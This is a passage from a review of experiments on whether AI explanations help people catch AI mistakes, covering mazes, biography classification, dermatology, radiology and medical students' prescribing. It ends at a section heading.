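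Whether an explanation lets users check the AI's answer also depends on the question. If users have to say which of three exits is closest, a path to the AI's choice doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that showing paths to all three would help, because users could compare them. Students could make a similar comparison when ChatGPT-5 gave rationales for all four LSAT options.

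Fok and Weld compared their thesis with 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification and the teams did not achieve complementary performance. In five, including the maze experiments, the explanations allowed verification and the teams achieved complementary performance. In the other three, two of them from Bansal's experiments, teams achieved complementary performance with explanations that did not allow verification, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

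The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classified the kitchen video tool as not allowing verification, although its explanations marked segments that users could watch for themselves. Classifying explanations before an experiment and then predicting the result would be a stronger test.

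Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of overreliance because it depends on how a case turns out. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and the AI predicts that both will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, then by that definition a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately in the first case and overrelied in the second, though nothing distinguished the applicants beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right. By that standard, it can be sensible to accept a highly accurate AI's answer even if the answer proves wrong. The usual definition is still useful for comparing displays when everyone sees the same AI mistakes.

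### Hard to solve or hard to decide

A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy, but this effect disappeared as decisions became harder. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and 97 also saw highlights from LIME marking the words that counted most for and against that answer.

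The researchers used 14 biographies that the AI had classified wrongly. Each participant judged nine of these without the AI and the other five with it, mixed with 14 that the AI had classified correctly. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged it without the AI. The score was 0 if everyone chose the same profession and 1 if people split evenly among all five professions. Scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.66.

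On the easiest biography, the estimated odds of accepting the AI's wrong answer were about 2.4 times as high without highlights as with them. The difference disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5. On the hardest biography, the odds were about 1.4 times as high with highlights as without them.

The evidence that highlights became less helpful as difficulty rose is modest (p = 0.039), and the evidence for a reversal is weaker. The change with difficulty was not significant when measured by how often people chose the correct profession, and people did about equally well on the hardest biographies with or without highlights. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but apparently not between biographies, so one or two unusual biographies could have strongly influenced the result.

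The two experiments made tasks hard in different ways, so their results on hard tasks don't conflict. A large maze takes more work, but it has a definite answer that anyone can find with enough patience, and a path makes that answer quick to check. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but it could plausibly describe someone in any of several professions. Seeing that the AI gave weight to the word "research" doesn't tell a reader whether the person is a professor or a psychologist. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction and call the second kind decision difficulty.

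The results on easy tasks are harder to reconcile. The cost-benefit account predicts that highlights should matter little when people can easily do the task themselves, yet highlights seem to have helped with easy biographies. One possible reason is that easy biographies left more room for improvement than easy mazes, on which people hardly ever followed the AI's mistakes. Highlights may also have drawn attention to poor reasons that people would otherwise have missed, much as RoboLeader's messages may have drawn attention to fog that was already on the map.

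Verifiability accounts for the results of both experiments better than effort alone. People who already know that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the AI's reasons for "teacher" are poor, and people who see a path go through a wall can reject it even if they couldn't have solved the maze. Neither check is possible when the user has no firm answer and the explanation supplies no proof. For such decisions, Zhang and colleagues suggest alternatives to explaining how the model works, such as showing relevant medical literature.

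### Do long experiments make people complacent?

Participants in these experiments often judge dozens of cases in a row, so they may get tired or bored and stop checking. Many people at work consult an AI only occasionally, so the experiments may overstate how common overreliance is in practice. In the cost-benefit account, tiredness increases the effort of checking.

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 47 people and the same five professions. Each participant classified 50 biographies with an AI that made one mistake in every block of five. Some did all 50 in one session, while others took a break of at least an hour between blocks. In each group, only some people saw highlighted words.

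In the single session, overreliance rose from an estimated 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, and people spent less time on each biography as they went on. Overreliance also rose among people who had short sessions with explanations. It fell slightly only among those who had short sessions without explanations. Averaged over all 50 biographies, overreliance did not differ significantly between the single session and the short ones.

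The study can't show whether long experiments cause overreliance. It had only about 12 people in each of its four groups, and everyone classified 50 biographies. Participants complained about the number of short sessions, which may have been as tiresome as one long session. People in the short sessions may also have used their phones, where the text was harder to read. Zhang and colleagues point out that people might come to trust an AI more over time, however the researchers arrange the sessions. A better test would compare people who judge five cases with people who judge 50.

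Fatigue could also have affected the maze experiments. Everyone had the same number of hard mazes to solve, so the length of the session alone can't explain why highlighted paths helped. But people without highlighted paths had more work to do on each maze and may have tired sooner. Fatigue that built up over the session could therefore explain some of the difference between 67% and 27%, and the difference might be smaller for people who solve a single maze. Comparing the groups on their first few mazes would help show how much fatigue contributed.

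## Explained diagnoses of skin disease and medical scans

Most people can't check a mole diagnosis as easily as they can check a path through a maze. They can see that the mole has an uneven edge but may not know how much that matters. Doctors know more about what these signs mean, so they may be better at rejecting wrong advice even when it comes with a convincing explanation.

Xu, Hu and colleagues studied how 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians used explained diagnoses of skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 as "Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people". The 2025 preprint gives the detailed results, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a statement from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), gives the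 same main figures for the published article.

### A simple task for the public and a hard one for doctors

Members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first learned a common checklist of warning signs, including asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two.

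The physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as Lyme disease and eczema, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Their AI was correct about 79% of the time. The researchers also gave this task to 320 medical students.

Each participant received one of four kinds of help:

- a bare prediction, consisting of the AI's diagnosis and its confidence
- a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the diagnosis
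- three similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written rationale from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can analyse images

GPT-4V wrote the rationales, but a different AI made the diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph along with the other AI's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list only reasons for that diagnosis. Its rationales therefore could not include evidence against the diagnosis or faithfully describe how the other AI had reached it. The similar photographs were also one-sided, since they all showed the condition the AI had named.

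Some participants worked human-first, giving their own answer before they saw the AI's help and then having the chance to revise that answer. The others worked AI-first, with the AI's help available from the start, and reconsidered their answer after the help disappeared from the screen.

### Written rationales made lay people follow the AI more

The table shows how much the AI's help changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points. The figures apparently come from those who worked human-first, since only they answered before seeing the AI's answer.

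| Kind of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of the four kinds of help, the written rationales did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. Averaged over all four, people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The AI alone was 83.3% accurate, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

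Nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary moles. With the AI's help, people correctly classified about 11 percentage points more of these, which meant fewer false alarms. They correctly classified only half a point more of the melanomas, a difference that could be due to chance. A missed melanoma can be fatal, while a false alarm may lead only to worry and a doctor's visit, so the rise in accuracy may overstate the benefit.

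The net-effect formula shows when a rationale is better than a bare prediction. The rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6):

net effect of the rationale = p × 4.8 − (1 − p) × 6.5

When p is 83.3%, the gain is about 2.9 points, which matches the difference between 7.7 and 4.8 in the table. The two terms cancel out when p is 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%. If these effects held for a less accurate AI, showing the prediction alone would work better when p is below about 58%.

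However, an AI that was right only 58% of the time would lower these users' accuracy with either kind of help. By the same calculation, the bare prediction lowers accuracy when the AI is right less than about 63% of the time, and the rationale does so below about 61%. For any AI accurate enough to be worth using here, the rationale would produce more right answers on average than the bare prediction. But the rationale reduces accuracy more when the AI is wrong, which matters most if those mistakes are dangerous.

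The 58% is a rough estimate. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss from rationales was statistically significant on its own. There is stronger evidence that rationales widened the gap between people's results when the advice was right and when it was wrong (p = 0.032). People might also rely less on an AI they knew to be less accurate, which would change both figures.

### A reason people could see but not weigh

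One of the AI's mistakes was to diagnose a dysplastic nevus, an unusual-looking but noncancerous mole, as a melanoma. The AI's rationale was that one half of the mole did not match the other. The participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so a look at the photograph would seem to confirm the diagnosis. They could verify that the mole was asymmetrical, but not that the asymmetry meant melanoma.

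Xu and colleagues say that the rationales rarely included invented features. More often, they cited features that were only partly present or hard to see. Lay readers may find these harder to detect than invented features, because the photograph shows something that matches the words.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, rationales raised lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps did and about 9 points more than similar photographs did. People were evidently responding to something other than the quality of the reasons. In the MIT News report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

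When the AI was wrong, rationales also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy.

### Did expertise protect the physicians?

The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with it. The share of cases in which one of their three diagnoses was right rose even more, from 16.1% to about 60%.

| Kind of help | Change in physicians' accuracy (first diagnosis) |
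|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 |
| Written rationale | +17.7 |

This is the reverse of the ranking for lay people, but the differences may be due to chance. Physicians did 8.1 points worse with the rationale than with the prediction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. Each combination of help and order had only about 19 physicians. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone, which is true of the averages but doesn't establish that explanations made them do worse.

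When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the four kinds of help. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors. In the Columbia statement, Xu says that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

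This is plausible, but the experiment was a weak test of it. The physicians started with few correct diagnoses, so the AI's errors could do little to lower their accuracy. If a physician replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, their accuracy stayed the same even though the AI had misled them. Lay people had only two options, so whenever a wrong prediction changed their mind, they switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

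The physicians also made limited use of the AI's correct diagnoses. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right about 79% of the time. They therefore put the correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases the AI got right, though some of them probably listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. People who give an AI's answers this little weight will lose little accuracy when it is wrong, whether or not they can recognise its mistakes.

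The medical students are a better comparison for the physicians than lay people are, because the students and physicians did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. It was also 7.3 percentage points higher among people with less knowledge of skin disease than among those with more.

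These results support the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure can't distinguish people who defer to the AI from people who don't know the answer. Suppose a physician ignored the AI and could diagnose 10% of the hard cases alone. If the AI was wrong on two hard cases, this physician would have an 81% chance of getting both wrong, and would then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before seeing the AI's advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). A clearer measure would be how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one.

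Rationales may have helped physicians in a different way. Confidence and accuracy were more closely related among physicians who read them (a correlation of 0.49) than among physicians without the AI (0.08), even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient to a specialist. But the correlation seems to compare physicians with one another, so it doesn't show that individual physicians knew which of their diagnoses were doubtful.

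### Seeing the AI's diagnosis first

Whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing the AI's advice made little difference to their final accuracy. Lay people who judged first ended 0.5 points higher than those who saw the advice first, while physicians who judged first ended 2 points lower than physicians who saw the advice first. Neither difference was significant.

Seeing the AI's suggestion first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people, and the largest increase among physicians was 19 points, for those who read rationales. After adjustment for other factors, neither group showed a significant difference between the orders. The Columbia statement says that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became noticeably more likely to defer to it, which is more confident than these figures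 justify.

The two increases don't show that order matters more for physicians than for lay people, because the groups had such different tasks. The orders also differed in whether people could see the AI's help when they gave their final answer. Those who worked human-first still could, while those who worked AI-first could not.

The accuracy of people who started with the AI's help barely changed when that help was removed. They may have anchored on the AI's answer in each case, which is different from anchoring on early experience with a system. Or they may have remembered the AI's advice and sensibly kept to it, since the AI was usually right.

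The physicians who appeared to resist wrong advice had worked human-first, considering the case before they saw the AI's advice. If order matters as much as Xu and colleagues suspect, physicians who see a rationale before considering the case may be less well protected against wrong advice.

### Trained clinicians misled by a biased model

Other experiments have found that wrong advice can mislead clinicians. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. All the clinicians saw an AI's predictions for some of the patients. The researchers randomly assigned 226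 clinicians to see image-based explanations as well, and 231 to see the predictions alone.

A standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' own baseline. An AI that the researchers had deliberately given a systematic bias lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. Because the biased AI's mistakes were systematic, the study gave users a good opportunity to recognise the bias from the explanations.

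The result also suggests that the physicians in the skin study resisted bad advice partly because of the type of task. Jabbour's clinicians had only three diseases to consider, so they probably started with more right answers that bad advice could turn into wrong ones.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays, most of whom did not specialise in it. For each X-ray, an AI named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Each person judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time in each set, though participants believed they were using four different AIs.

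Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four sets. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a gain of less than 3 points when it is right is enough to offset a loss of 6.2 points when it is wrong.

Participants liked the text best and the heat maps least. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were equally accurate. As in the RoboLeader experiments, the display that reassured people most was not the one that best helped them catch mistakes.

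Radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be partly correct even when the diagnosis is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but gives the wrong cause. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was rated relatively high, people were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. The accurate description of the image had made a wrong diagnosis more believable, as with the asymmetry of the harmless mole.

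Text combined with a heat map worked best when correct advice came with a good explanation and wrong advice came with a poor one. In these cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people combined clues from the text and the heat map. For instance, if the text describes fluid at the base of the lung but the heat map highlights the shoulder, the reader has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

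When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the AI's diagnosis, people tended to do worse with both text and a heat map than with no explanation. Users can't tell in advance whether the two match, so showing both formats is useful only if the AI's explanations usually get worse when its diagnoses do. The researchers chose cases with a wide range of explanation quality, so the results don't show how often that happens in practice.

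These participants had medical training, but text explanations still made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Expertise may protect people from this only if it is expertise in the task itself.

### Why step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience. Some worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, another older OpenAI model.

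| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover both correct and incorrect explanations. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from either of the other outputs.

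Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The last column gives little support for this. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, no better than those who saw little or no explanation. The reasoning did make them somewhat more willing to accept right diagnoses. They followed 91% to 94% of these, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw little or no explanation.

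The researchers generated each output separately, and GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly this way, compared with 15 when it gave little explanation and 13 when it listed five possibilities. Each extra correct diagnosis could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, so three could raise it by up to 15. Better advice could therefore account for much of the 7.2-point advantage that step-by-step reasoning had over the brief output, and all of its 9.7-point advantage over the list.

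The researchers tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage was no longer significant among patients for whom all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, though this left fewer cases to compare. Asking a model to reason step by step may be worthwhile even if the reasoning mainly improves its answers. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

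One patient's case shows how the format of GPT-4's answer can change its diagnosis. She had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and signs of cancer in her liver and elsewhere. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it took the long blindness as a sign that the disease had started in the eye, and correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread. When it listed five possibilities, it put another kind of cancer first and left out melanoma.

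A list of diagnoses can mislead because it looks complete. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists who saw five named diagnoses were less likely to think of a sixth. This may be why listing alternatives did not help the radiologists, although students did well with ChatGPT-5's rationales for all four options on LSAT questions. The right answer to an LSAT question is always among the options, but GPT-4's list left out the correct diagnosis for one patient in five. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists also followed it far more often than they followed wrong diagnoses in other formats. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes with each format, and some may have been harder to spot.

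Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which doctors benefited more from diagnostic suggestions they received before forming a hypothesis. This is a reason to be cautious about always having doctors judge first. An early suggestion can anchor doctors on the wrong diagnosis, but if they receive it late, they may have already stopped considering alternatives.

### Explanations for specialists

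Two further studies tested what explanations add for specialists who already have an AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant.

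Explanations that resembled a dermatologist's own reasoning did somewhat better in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists, averaged over cases with and without melanoma, rose from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

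A heat map shows specialists where to look, but they may have already looked there. An explanation in dermatologists' own terms gives them reasons they can compare with the image and know how to weigh. GPT-4V's rationales gave lay people similar reasons, but a short lesson on warning signs had not taught them how often harmless moles are also asymmetrical.

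## Explained drug recommendations to medical students

Medical students know much more about disease than the lay people in the skin study, but less than practising doctors. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how written reasons for AI advice affected 257 students in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school in Hubei, China. Each student worked through 15 prescribing scenarios from a bank of 817 cases that Chinese medical schools and examiners use. The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right in 73.4% of the 817 cases.

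Each scenario had five options, one of them correct. Students divided 100% among the options according to how likely each seemed, saw the AI's advice, and then did so again. The researchers drew cards to assign each student to one of four kinds of advice. The advice gave either a single recommendation or percentages, such as 70% for B and 30% for A, and came with or without reasons.

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives an example in which the AI recommends option B because the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen, a high white blood cell count and tenderness at a spot associated with appendicitis. Students in the groups without reasons would see only that the AI recommends B.

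### Reasons helped more often than they hurt

Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that students finally gave to the correct option.

| | Without reasons | With reasons | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The net-effect formula gives the average over all cases:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

Khanna and colleagues call this pattern the "AI Transparency Paradox", but giving students reasons for the recommendations made them more accurate on average, by the study's measure. The table below shows why. The figures for students' first answers come from the earlier draft, and the shares in the second column are estimates based on the published averages.

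| First answer and AI's advice | Share of decisions | Probability on correct option at first | After advice alone | After advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45% | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Student wrong, AI right | 28% | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Student right, AI wrong | 8% | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Both wrong | 18% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Reasons mattered mainly when the student and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. In those cases, reasons moved students about 14 points further towards the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was right. But the AI corrected a student's mistake more than three times as often as it contradicted a correct answer.

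The third row also shows that most of the harm came from the advice itself. Students who started with the right answer lost 44 points after wrong advice without reasons, and adding reasons increased the loss by 14.

The gain and the loss cancel out when the AI is right in about 44% of cases (4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9)). At the least favourable ends of the two confidence intervals, a gain of 4.9 and a loss of 8.0, the break-even point rises to about 62%, which is still below GPT-4o's accuracy.

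This calculation assumes that both effects would be the same with a less accurate AI. Students might trust such an AI less, and they would start with the right answer in more of the cases it got wrong, so reasons could do more harm in those cases. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the mistakes that reasons caused were three times as harmful as those they prevented, the break-even point would rise to 70%.

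### The accuracy measure rewards certainty

Suppose two students always favour the AI's option. One gives it 73% and splits the rest evenly among the other options, and the other gives it 100%. They would prescribe the same drug every time. But the first puts an average of about 55% on the correct option and the second puts 73%, so the second looks much more accurate only because they are more certain.

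The experiment paid students by a fairer rule, which earned them the most if they stated their real beliefs. They received 2 yuan minus the squared differences between their probabilities and the truth, which is 100% for the correct option and 0% for the others. Under this rule, the first student would earn about 1.56 yuan per scenario and the second 1.47, because the deduction is largest when a student is certain and wrong.

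The plan that the team registered in January 2025, *Belief Updating under AI Advice* (Khanna, 2025), named this score as its measure of accuracy. The paper's main results use the probability on the correct option instead, but the average score can be worked out from its published figures. Multiplying out the squares gives:

score = 1 + 2 × probability on the correct option − sum of the squared probabilities

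The last term is also the paper's measure of confidence. It is 0.2 for someone who gives each option 20% and 1 for someone who is certain. Reasons raised it from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right, and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. The average scores are therefore:

| | Without reasons | With reasons | Effect (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 1.86 | 1.95 | +0.09 |
| AI wrong | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
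| All cases | 1.48 | 1.51 | +0.03 |

The average effect is still positive, but it is far smaller than the 0.14 to 0.17 difference the team chose its sample size to detect. Break-even accuracy rises from 44% to about 61%. So part of the 3.3-point gain came from students becoming more certain, which would not always change what they prescribed. A doctor who feels certain of a wrong answer is also less likely to order another test.

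The registered plan did not mention comparing right and wrong advice. The comparison is still reasonable, since it is the obvious way to study overreliance, but it lacks the extra support that preregistration would have given it.

### How fluent reasons could mislead

Khanna and colleagues explain the results with a model in which students treat a well-written reason as evidence that the advice is right. Language models write fluently whether or not their advice is correct, so treating fluency as evidence moves students' beliefs too far towards the AI's answer.

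In simplified notation, *b* is a student's belief in an option before the AI recommends it, and *p* is the AI's accuracy. The belief after the advice is:

b × p × w / (b × p × w + (1 − b) × (1 − p) / 4)

The 4 reflects the assumption that a wrong AI is equally likely to choose any of the four wrong options. The persuasiveness weight, *w*, is how much more persuasive the reasons make the advice. It equals e^(λq), where *q* is how good the reasons seem, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily good-seeming reasons sway the student. Without reasons, *w* is 1.

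If a student gives option B a 30% chance and an AI with 73% accuracy then recommends B without giving reasons, the student's belief in B should rise to 0.219 / (0.219 + 0.047), or 82%. If the AI gives reasons that seem fairly good (q = 0.7) and λ is 1, *w* is about 2 and the belief rises to 90%. The extra 8 percentage points come from the other four options, which helps if B is correct but hurts if one of the others is.

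Running the formula backwards shows how accurate students seemed to think the AI was. A student who went from 30% to 90% would be treating it as about 84% accurate. When the AI gave reasons, students on average acted as if it were 88.2% accurate in cases where it was right and 79.2% accurate in cases where it was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues stress that when the AI was right, students who saw its reasons acted as if it were 15.2 points more accurate than it was. But students who saw no reasons already acted as if the AI were 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong, so reasons added only about 4 and 3 points. The instructions had also said only that the AI was more than 70% accurate, so assuming 85% was consistent with what students knew.

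The similar increases for right and wrong advice are consistent with both having come with equally persuasive reasons. But the paper's outcome measures don't include any rating of the reasons themselves, so that remains an assumption.

Other research supports part of this. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) found that language models asked to explain a wrong answer can make it look correct, often by reframing the question or selecting details that favour the answer. Marusich and colleagues cite a study in which deliberately misleading explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones. Both studies used explanations deliberately produced to defend wrong answers, whereas GPT-4o was meant to answer correctly, so its explanations of wrong answers might more often contain visible mistakes.

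People may have learned from dealing with other people to trust good explanations. The earlier draft cites research on financial advice in which explanations helped correct answers spread, mainly because people who knew the answer gave richer explanations. Khanna and colleagues suggest that this difference in richness disappears when a language model writes the explanation.

The model also leaves out the possibility that reasons contain useful information. If the AI mentions a symptom the student overlooked, the student should become more confident in its advice. Some of what the model classifies as persuasion may be learning, especially when the AI was right.

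Khanna and colleagues also conclude that reasons made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because reasons increased the change in students' beliefs more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But students already agreed with most of the AI's right answers, so their beliefs could not change much in those cases. When the AI was wrong, more of them started with a different answer. The larger change could reflect these initial answers rather than a loss of judgment.

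### Percentages did not protect students

Showing percentages might be expected to make students more cautious. Khanna and colleagues found instead that reasons did more harm alongside percentages.

| Probability on the correct option | Single recommendation | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, without reasons | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| AI right, with reasons | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| AI wrong, without reasons | 10.4% | 18.2% |
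| AI wrong, with reasons | 7.3% | 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, students who saw percentages did 6.6 points worse with explanations than without them, and students who saw a single recommendation did 3.1 points worse. Khanna and colleagues suggest that students shown only a percentage may still doubt the AI, and that a convincing explanation removes that doubt.

The difference of 3.5 points is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw percentages also put more probability on the correct option when they saw no reasons, so it could fall further. Adding reasons undid much of the percentages' protection against wrong advice, but these students still put more probability on the correct option than students who saw a single recommendation.

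In the model, the two formats carry the same information because the AI's remaining probability is assumed to be spread evenly over the other four options. The paper's example of 70% for B and 30% for A does not fit this assumption, because it gives a second choice and rules out the other three options. The registered plan also describes the groups as seeing one suggestion or two. Percentages may have helped because a second suggestion will sometimes be correct when the first is wrong.

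### Competent students who were unsure

Khanna and colleagues also divided students by competence, measured by the accuracy of their first answers, and by their confidence in those answers. The last column shows the result of the net-effect formula with an AI accuracy of 73%.

| Students | Effect when AI was right | Effect when AI was wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
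| More competent, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less competent, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less competent, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

Explanations helped confident but less competent students most. These students had many wrong answers to correct, and the explanations seem to have persuaded them to give these up. When the AI was wrong, explanations did the most harm to students who were competent but unsure. Without explanations, these students stayed with the correct option 22.4% of the time, more than any other group. With explanations, this fell to 10.0%.

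Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations help confident students and harm competent ones, but only one group had a net loss, and that loss of 0.7 points is well within the standard error of about 2. The earlier draft reported a gain of 1.0 for the same group from the same accuracy figures, and the later paper's discussion still gives that figure. An appendix lists a net loss of 2.0 points for the most competent quarter of students, but the effects printed beside it, a gain of 4.2 and a loss of 10.0, work out to a net gain of 0.4.

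Explanations may still help less when people already do well alone, as on Bansal's beer reviews, but these data don't show that competent students would be better off without explanations.

### From students to doctors

The paper calls its participants physicians throughout, although all were students. It argues that real physicians, who are short of time, would probably be even more susceptible to explanations. Time pressure could have this effect, but experience could make physicians less susceptible, and the physicians in the skin study lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong.

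In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), working doctors did not respond more to AI advice when it was explained. The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose without it. When the AI also listed the factors that had mattered most, the shift was 85 ml an hour. The shift in the dose of the blood-pressure drug was the same with or without the list.

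A list of factors is less persuasive than a paragraph of medical reasoning, and some doctors said the factors made no physiological sense, so the study doesn't show that doctors would resist GPT-4o's reasons. It also doesn't show whether the AI improved their prescriptions, because nobody knows the ideal doses. What doctors said about the explanations' usefulness was unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, which is a reason not to rely on their own reports of how much the advice influenced them.

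Results differ even among students. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to see correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The students answered 25 questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the comparison group had no AI help, according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy.

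That makes the lack of benefit surprising, because correct advice by itself helped Khanna's students a great deal. The novices may have been unable to follow the explanations or may have distrusted them. The trial also gave each group explanations that were either entirely correct or entirely wrong, which may exaggerate the effects of real AI output, as AACE Endocrine AI (2026) notes. Students in Khanna's experiment saw a mixture, and their instructions said they would learn the correct answer after each scenario, so they had some chance to discover that fluent reasons could be wrong.

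### Explaining only when the AI is confident

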